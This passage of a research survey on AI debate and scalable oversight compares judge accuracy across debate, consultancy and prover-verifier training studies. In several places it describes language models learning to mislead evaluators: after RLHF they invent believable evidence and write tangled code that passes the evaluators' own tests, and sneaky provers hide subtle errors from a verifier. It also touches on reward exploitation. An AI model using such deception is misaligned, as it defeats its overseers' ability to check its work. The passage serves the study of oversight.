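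| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Cooperative procedure | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate more than doubled the judges' accuracy, but this is weak evidence about their judgement. One of the two models was always right, so judges could have reached 50% by picking a side at random. The cooperative procedure did better than 50%, but slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model.

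Because an overseer may not know which model is stronger, Jiang and colleagues also balanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Across the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets, the cooperative procedure averaged about 59% and debate about 42%. Always siding with the stronger model would have scored about 50%, so the cooperative discussion did more than let that model win.

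To see how the benefit depends on the judge, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by how well they answered each set of questions alone. The cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did worse than debate with the two stronger groups, by 3.7% and 2.8%. This comparison used only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, because the judges' abilities varied too little on the other pair's questions.

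A simple formula explains why such a reversal could happen. Let *q* be the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the two models disagree. In debate they never stop disagreeing, so judge accuracy is about *q*. In the cooperative procedure,

judge accuracy ≈ share of questions on which both end up right + *q* × share on which they still disagree

Suppose the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on a wrong one 37% of the time and still disagree on the other 3%. Judge accuracy is then between 60% and 63% whatever the judge's ability. A judge with a *q* of 50% would do better with this procedure than with debate, and a judge with a *q* of 75% would do worse.

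The real figures were similar. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no oversight. Accuracy depended on how readily the models switched from wrong answers to right ones, which they did not always do. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, often from a right answer to a wrong one, so the final answer was usually Claude's.

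### What a weak judge needs

Elasky and colleagues agree with Jiang and colleagues that a weak judge cannot decide between expert arguments it does not understand, but the two groups propose different remedies. Jiang and colleagues want to leave the judge less to decide. Elasky and colleagues want a judge good enough to check specific objections, and suggest testing the judge on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate.

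The second approach works below the floor, but only if the strong models are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that they are, and say that dishonest models would undermine both debate and the cooperative procedure. But a judge that accepts 605 of 607 shared answers offers little protection when both models give the same wrong answer, whether through dishonesty or by mistake. A judge that checks objections could catch at least some of those cases.

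Asking a weak judge to think harder is not enough to turn it into such a judge. When the DeepMind team told its judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, their accuracy stayed the same or fell. The team suspected that the judges were ignoring good arguments in favour of their own, poorer reasoning. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested more recent model judges and found that debates about claims with nothing hidden from the judge helped some and made others less accurate.

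The two accounts predict different results when a very weak judge is replaced by a slightly better one. If checking is what counts, accuracy should rise noticeably in debate once the judge can follow the critic's objections, but hardly change in the cooperative procedure. Elasky and colleagues tried the debate half of this test by giving the smaller Qwen pair a newer judge, Qwen3.5-4B. The new judge kept repeating itself, and they considered its scores too unreliable to report.

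## Human judges of AI debates

Most debate experiments use model judges because they are cheap and quick. Developers also need to know whether debates help human judges, who may be misled by different arguments. The experiments with human judges are much smaller, and only two compared stronger debaters with weaker ones.

### Arguments that did not help

In the earliest of these experiments, people both wrote and judged the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times larger for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

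The 194 judges could look at the whole story for 90 seconds. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. Judges who read the arguments did no better than those who ignored them.

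The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had replied to the other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added replies. The study used the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the replies as well. None of these differences was significant.

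Judges could also decline to answer. When the scoring rewarded caution more strongly, they gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time, with or without arguments.

In the second experiment, even the judges who saw no arguments saw the quotations. The result therefore means that arguments added nothing to the quotations, but the experiment did not measure how much the quotations helped. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' study also did best with quotations alone.

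### People as debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters and chose when to stop. They finished by giving a probability for each answer, and received

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

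Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer a 90% chance scores about −0.15, an undecided judge scores −1, and a judge who gives it a 10% chance scores −3.32. Judges did best by giving honest probabilities and stopping once another round was unlikely to help. They competed on a leaderboard and learned the correct answer after every session.

The researchers also had GPT-4 take the debaters' and consultants' places. Across 413 sessions, judge accuracy was:

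| Debaters or consultants | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| People | 74% | 84% |

With human debaters, the advantage of debate over consultancy was significant (p = 0.04). Replacing GPT-4 with more skilled people raised accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six points in consultancy, the same pattern that Khan and colleagues found with model judges. Neither change was significant, and the difference between human and GPT-4 debate had a standard error of about five points.

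GPT-4 also differed from the human debaters in ways other than general skill. It was bad at defending wrong answers, possibly because it was trained to be honest. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a less useful source of evidence. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people.

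Human debate was the only procedure whose average score beat the −1 that a judge would have scored by giving each answer a 50% chance and stopping immediately. It averaged −0.89, while the other three procedures averaged between −1.16 and −1.24.

Michael and colleagues then examined why judges reached wrong verdicts in the sessions with human debaters. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More skilled debaters should miss less evidence, and more skilled consultants should hide it better, which would explain why the two trends go in opposite directions. But the researchers point out that the debater with the wrong answer would also become more skilled.

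### Model debaters and trained judges

Khan and colleagues repeated their hidden-text experiment with people judging debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo that used best-of-16 selection. They trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well the trainees agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the answer key. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks.

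Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% of the time in consultancy. They were more accurate than the GPT-4-Turbo judge by 12 percentage points in debate and 24 in consultancy. In a separate run with 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

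The researchers also tested two weaker debaters with human judges: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, which model judges had rated 62 Elo points below GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, which they had rated 201 points below it. This experiment covered 32 questions and 519 judgements, including consultancies. People were less accurate with either debater than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%.

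This is direct evidence that stronger debaters help people, but it has two weaknesses. Each experiment used different questions, which may have varied in difficulty. Results for the two weaker debaters were also very similar, although their ratings were 139 points apart. Claude's rating was closer to GPT-4-Turbo's than to GPT-3.5-Turbo's, yet accuracy was clearly lower with Claude than with GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that the arguments that persuade people differ from those that persuade models.

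Among the GPT-4 models, more selection brought no obvious benefit. The team's first human experiment used GPT-4 without best-of-N or revision, and the main one used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The main experiment's 88% is near the low end of the 86–92% range. The questions and instructions changed between experiments, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

In the first experiment, people were right at least 86% of the time with GPT-4 debaters, while judges in Michael and colleagues' study reached only 78% with GPT-4 debaters and no selection. Both experiments used the version of GPT-4 that can read 32,000 tokens, so differences in instructions, questions and judges probably account for most of the gap.

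### Judges with beliefs of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about Covid, on which many people already had firm views, whereas people usually have no opinion about what happens in a story they haven't read. Of its 68 judges, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptical of vaccines and masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite reliable sources for the true version of a claim and misinformation for the false one.

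| Judges | Before and after consultancy | Before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics (p = 0.2). When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time.

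The comparison with consultancy was not entirely fair. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better. The seven-point gain is more reliable than the ten-point advantage over consultancy because it compares the same people before and after a debate, though less careful judges might have gained less.

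Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one debate or consultancy. Their five experiments, published in October 2026, had 507 participants in total. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than any used in the earlier human experiments. They argued about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The judges were not experts and had agreed not to look anything up.

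One debate was about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. People who wrongly think that no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second answer. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half of the judges started with a false general belief of this kind.

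Ninety-two people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered it again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in debate.

Debate helped judges tell the right answer from the wrong one, although their final accuracy was only 57.6%. With 92 judges, that is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, and because their accuracy started below 50%, part of the gain could come from judges simply becoming unsure. But unsure judges should have abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones. Instead, 19 of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the other 38 switched to the wrong one.

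Much of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

### Combining several verdicts

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three after the experiments, so group members did not vote together or influence one another. With majority voting, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028), the highest final accuracy of any procedure with human judges.

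A simple model shows why voting helps after a debate but not before. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

majority accuracy = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 42.5% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy only if the debate has made the average judge more likely to be right than wrong. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human verdicts on each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

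Shared false beliefs remained a problem after the debate. Confidence-weighted voting was then right only 44.4% of the time in groups where most members had started with such a belief, compared with 86.1% in the other groups.

Discussing the debate online in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes did not further improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

In some panels of models, discussion seemed to favour wrong answers. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, then had them discuss debates in groups of three. Outnumbered judges with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false belief gave up the wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. In groups of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

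The pattern appeared only in panels of identical models, so it does not show that people who are right give way more often. In panels of three that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and outnumbered judges gave up right answers less often (18.7% of the time) than wrong ones (25.8%). Even in the identical panels of three, an analysis that accounted for the judges' confidence found no significant difference (p = 0.22).

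### Why the results differ

| What the judge could use | Debaters | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story for five minutes, and quotations | People | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Quotations from a hidden story | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Quotations from a hidden story | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Quotations from a hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Sources cited about Covid | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
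| Arguments about technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

As with model judges, access to the text probably explains most of the difference between the reading experiments. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment could search the story and already had useful quotations, so they were right three quarters of the time without seeing any arguments.

The same explanation may cover the technology debates. Most of those judges knew little about the subject and could not look it up, so a fact about a fusion experiment was as inaccessible to them as a fact about an unread story, even though no one had hidden a text from them. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

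The length of the debates seems to matter less. Michael and colleagues thought the chance of another round would discourage debaters from lying, because an opponent could still expose the lie. They also found that the judge had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates with a wrong verdict. But human judges did just as well in Khan and colleagues' fixed three-round debates, and a second round did not help Arnesen and colleagues' model judge.

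Training and incentives may matter more, although no one has tested them separately. The judges in the two hidden-story experiments practised for weeks, and those in Michael and colleagues' experiment also met to discuss what had gone wrong. Most people in the technology experiments were probably new to judging debates and saw only one. Parrish and colleagues also kept only their better judges but found no benefit, so careful selection was not enough by itself.

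Harder questions lower the judge's accuracy but do not necessarily make debate less useful. In an experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the model judge answered 82.5% of easy questions correctly after a debate and 73.5% after consultancy. On hard questions, it was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after consultancy, so debate's advantage was nine percentage points at both difficulty levels.

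The apparent benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. The 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported is 28 points above unaided judges but only 10 above consultancy. Comparisons with consultancy are especially misleading for studying trends, because judges become less accurate in consultancy as consultants become better liars. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4 with people as debaters and consultants turned a two-point disadvantage for debate into a ten-point advantage, but half of that change came from less accurate verdicts in consultancy.

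### What is known about stronger debaters

Of these experiments, only those by Michael et al. and Khan et al. varied the strength of the debaters. The others can show whether debate helps people, but not whether it helps more as the debaters improve. Comparing the experiments by date would not show this either. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, yet the judges of its debates finished 30 points less accurate than the judges of GPT-4-Turbo's, because the tasks and the judges were different.

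Both comparisons suggest that people judge better with stronger debaters. But one difference was not statistically significant, and the other came from separate sets of questions. Both also used stories that were hidden from the judges but that debaters could quote, so neither tested whether stronger debaters improve people's verdicts on problems they can see in full.

Carro and colleagues varied only the judges. Debate helped the human judges, even though the capability gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. This result does not fit a simple rule that debate helps less as the gap widens. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best at intermediate gaps, but note that people and models also differ in other ways.

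### Can model judges stand in for people?

Since so little of the evidence on stronger debaters comes from people, the case for a rising trend depends mainly on model judges. Carro and colleagues gave the technology debates to both:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
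| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant, but the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were not. People gained the most, but all the models except Gemma finished well ahead of them. The models had probably seen many of the relevant facts in training, so most of them had fewer mistakes to correct than people did.

To make the starting points more similar, the researchers told models to hold false general beliefs. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under these instructions fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if given strong reasons, so the results may depend on which instruction a model followed. The people in the experiment, by contrast, actually held their beliefs.

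A model can be as accurate as human judges and still be a poor substitute for them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people and GPT-4o without a persona were each right about 70% of the time after a debate. People and models without personas agreed on 67.9% of verdicts, compared with the roughly 58% expected if their mistakes were unrelated (0.7² + 0.3²). Their mistakes therefore overlapped somewhat, but not enough for the model's verdict to reliably predict which debates would mislead a person. GPT-4o judges with personas based on the human participants were more accurate, at up to 78.5%, but agreed with people no more often.

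On the hidden-story debates, Khan and colleagues' model judge was overconfident, while people were underconfident. Keeping only human verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of them and raised accuracy to 94%. People judging the Covid claims, however, were overconfident, particularly when they were more than 80% sure.

These differences matter if developers use a model judge to train debaters whose arguments people will later read. The debaters would learn what persuades the model, but in the experiment with weaker debaters, a 139-point difference in the model judges' ratings hardly affected people's accuracy. Training with human judges instead would not remove the risk, because models trained on human approval can learn to mislead people. A better test of the trend would have people judge debaters of many strengths on the same questions.

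## Whether stronger models argue in ways that are easier to check

Stronger debaters might help judges because they explain themselves better. A clear argument makes it easier for the judge to find the decisive fact or step and check it. Researchers call this ease of checking legibility.

If legibility explains the rising trends, judges should benefit even without an opponent in the room. A fixed judge that reads one model's work should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones as that model grows stronger. Accuracy alone is a poor test of this, because it also rises when the model simply makes fewer mistakes. In an invented example, a judge accepts every correct solution but catches only some of the wrong ones:

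| Model | Solutions that are correct | Wrong solutions the judge rejects | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Stronger | 50% | 30% | 65% |

Legibility predicts that the share of wrong solutions the judge rejects should rise. Here it falls, yet accuracy still goes up.

The debate experiments give some reason to doubt that stronger models argue in ways that are easier to check. Khan and colleagues' judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, although those consultants had to defend wrong answers half the time. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own solution, and its arguments made judges more likely to agree with the solution whether or not it was right. In debates, the advantage of arguing the correct side grew as debaters became stronger, but those debaters had opponents and a program that checked their quotations.

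### Better critics and harder outputs

The first evidence on this question comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained five GPT-3-style models of different strengths. Each model learned to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to critique these summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Human labellers decided whether summaries had flaws and whether critiques were helpful.

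The labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. Part of this difference must reflect better summaries. But the stronger models' flaws were also harder for a fixed critic to check. Among summaries in which labellers had found a flaw, the same critic wrote a helpful critique less often if a larger model had written the summary.

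Larger models also wrote better critiques, and this ability improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, so they more often wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries. As a model improves, its subtler mistakes can make oversight harder for someone working alone, but an overseer helped by a critic that improves alongside the model may catch more of them.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people, using their strongest model as the critic. Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when they saw the model's critiques. Some of the extra criticisms could have been mistaken, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a hidden flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, which means they still missed more than half of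 the flaws even with help. The summary's writer considered about the same share of their criticisms valid in both cases (73% alone, 71% with critiques).

A critic can help an overseer only with the flaws it puts into words. To find out whether models could detect flaws that they failed to explain, the researchers compared three abilities:

- **Generating** is the average quality of a single answer.
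- **Discriminating** is the quality of the answer the model picks from two when it scores each for the likelihood of a flaw.
- **Critiquing** is the quality of the answer picked from two when the model criticises both and a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are flawless, and that share rises to 52% when the model picks the answers it scores highest, and to 47% when a person picks using the model's critiques. The five-point gap suggests that the model can detect some flaws that it cannot or does not explain.

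On summaries, picking by score beat picking by critique by about the same margin at every model size. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed. Critiques did worse than scores on logic puzzles but better on addition and reading questions, which is possible because the checker throws out invalid critiques. Larger models thus became better critics without clearly getting better at explaining everything they could detect.

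The researchers had no strong reason to think the favourable trend in self-criticism was fundamental. They had trained their models only to imitate human examples, and did not know whether the trend would continue under reinforcement learning.

### Right answers that are hard to follow

Reinforcement learning for correct answers can make a model's work harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it wrote longer solutions and began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

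In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, making nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

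This experiment made one model more accurate through training. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead compared 12 open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Two much smaller models then read each piece up to a certain point, ranging from the first few per cent to the end, and tried to finish the problem from there. Their average accuracy measured how useful the reasoning was to a weaker reader. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved, so a stronger model could not score higher just by being right more often.

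More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. The pattern had large exceptions:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

Across the 12 models' overall rankings, the correlation is only about −0.2. The models also came from different developers, so differences in training may matter more than differences in ability. These results are weak evidence that capability harms clarity, but they don't show any improvement in clarity as capability increases.

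Continuing someone's reasoning is also a different task from checking it. Roytburg and colleagues still found that their measure helped predict how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, though it helped less when the reasoning depended on facts.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded clarity directly, using a procedure called a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, judges them. The verifier typically has about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

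Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover starts again from its original weights and trains in both roles against this verifier.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the training data for the next verifier.

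To set the reward, the prover writes several solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let *v* be a solution's verifier score minus the average for the group. Then

reward = *v* if *v* > 0 and the solution fits the role

reward = −*v* if *v* > 0 and the solution does not fit the role

reward = −1 if *v* ≤ 0

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. In the helpful role, a solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore receives a reward of 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is incorrect. The procedure needs an answer key to determine which solutions are correct. By contrast, ordinary training on a judge's approval rewards a convincing mistake as much as a convincing correct answer.

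OpenAI published examples of how the deceptions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it used five times Aliya's age for Shawna, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic was now correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

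Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers to attack the verifiers and found that the verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Smaller verifiers, with a thousandth of the prover's compute, remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

Training the prover to write clearly for a small model also made its solutions easier for people to check, although no human had rated the solutions for clarity. In the main human experiment, 75 contractors gave about 16,000 judgements. They checked the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, while the prover solved many more problems than the original model.

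There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. Contractors' accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements.

The training worked only with some gaps in compute between prover and verifier. Results were similar when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training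 settings as the cause.

### The cost of clarity

Training a model to write clearer solutions made it less accurate than training it only for correctness, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover achieved about half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

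Part of the loss in accuracy may arise because the model must write for a weak reader while it is still working out the answer, which leaves it less freedom to explore. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to make its work readable, and training a second to turn the result into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models, using Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and Qwen2 1.5B as verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and training discouraged it from making a wrong answer look convincing. On a test of 1,024 mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A version of the original game, in which one model did both jobs, scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this model had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score.

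The translated solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. Translation can also help a reader confirm that an answer is right without revealing how the solver reached it, and some kinds of oversight depend on that information.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that an alternative approach, letting people reward the explanations they find convincing, made wrong answers harder to catch. They compared two models with 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using automatic scorers in place of people during training.

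One model answered questions about QuALITY stories and justified its answers. Its scorer was trained either on people's verdicts on such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot replies. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded based on whether they passed the two easiest tests available. This stood in for human approval because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs by running a few easy cases.

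Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
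| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely improved at the tasks. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy cannot explain the increase there. After the model was trained on verdicts about story arguments, people's error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

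The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers after training as before. They used the full three minutes on story answers in both cases, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. But the trained models' errors were harder to catch. The story model, which had sometimes contradicted itself before training, stopped doing so and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it often failed an evaluator's first test.

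These were small models even by 2024 standards, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. The experiment also doesn't compare stronger models with weaker ones, since the training hardly changed how well the models did the tasks. But it shows that a more polished and consistent argument can be harder to check when the answer is wrong.

In a further test, Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved, and the training avoided most of the deception, with people accepting far fewer additional wrong answers than after training on approval. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On story questions, the model did not learn to explain itself. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. On programs, people became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

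### When persuasive arguments are not the clearest ones

An argument can also win for reasons other than clarity. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas. To find each model's own view, they asked it every question five times and took the most common answer. They kept only questions on which all four models gave the same answer when the wording changed. The models then argued both for and against their views, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

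All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without being told the model's view, it usually preferred those written against the model's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found they tended to give more evidence and attack the other side more. The researchers suggest a parallel with people, whose lies often take more effort and are more elaborate, but say it is unclear whether this applies to models.

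The two results may conflict less than they appear to. The debate judge chose the same side in about 84% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, so its own opinions probably decided many of them. If the judge usually shared the debaters' views, a debater arguing sincerely would usually also be arguing for the side the judge already favoured. GPT-5 compared the quality of individual arguments rather than choosing the side it agreed with, although its opinions could have affected those ratings too.

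The questions had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues could not measure judge accuracy. Their findings are still a reason to be cautious about using Elo ratings as evidence of legibility. A debater may be more persuasive on one side because the judge already leans that way, or because the evidence is stronger, even if its explanations are no clearer.

### Whether clarity comes with capability

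A model cannot show the key step of a solution it cannot find, so clear arguments require some ability, but the evidence suggests that ability alone is not enough. Saunders and colleagues found that a fixed critic did worse on summaries from stronger models, and Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. The best evidence that a model can become both more accurate and easier to check comes from training that rewarded both.

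That training only partly solves the problem of oversight. It succeeded mainly on easy math problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the clearer writing carries over to problems without known answers. Developers could instead train a critic, rewarding it for convincing a judge of the truth, without constraining how the solver works.

Easier checking can explain part of the rising trend in debates about hidden texts, where stronger debaters gave the judge more and longer quotations that a program had verified. But there is little sign that stronger models make their reasoning easier for a judge to follow unless they are trained to.

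## What happens when models are trained to win over the judge

Most of the favourable debate results come from models that no one had trained to debate. Researchers made the debaters more persuasive by switching models, rewriting prompts or keeping the best of a few drafts. Arnesen and colleagues did train theirs, and judge accuracy rose by only four percentage points. Sustained reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a model to persuade the judge. It changes the model's weights after each batch of verdicts, and a run may repeat this hundreds of times. If a trick wins over the judge on one problem, the model becomes more likely to use it on later ones.

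### Stronger models and flawed rewards

Two studies from 2022 reached different conclusions about whether more capable models exploit a flawed reward more. Gao and colleagues optimised a smaller and a larger language model against the same scorer and found that the larger one did not exploit it more. The larger model had less to gain because it started from a higher true score. But they warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and that their results might not hold for models that were.

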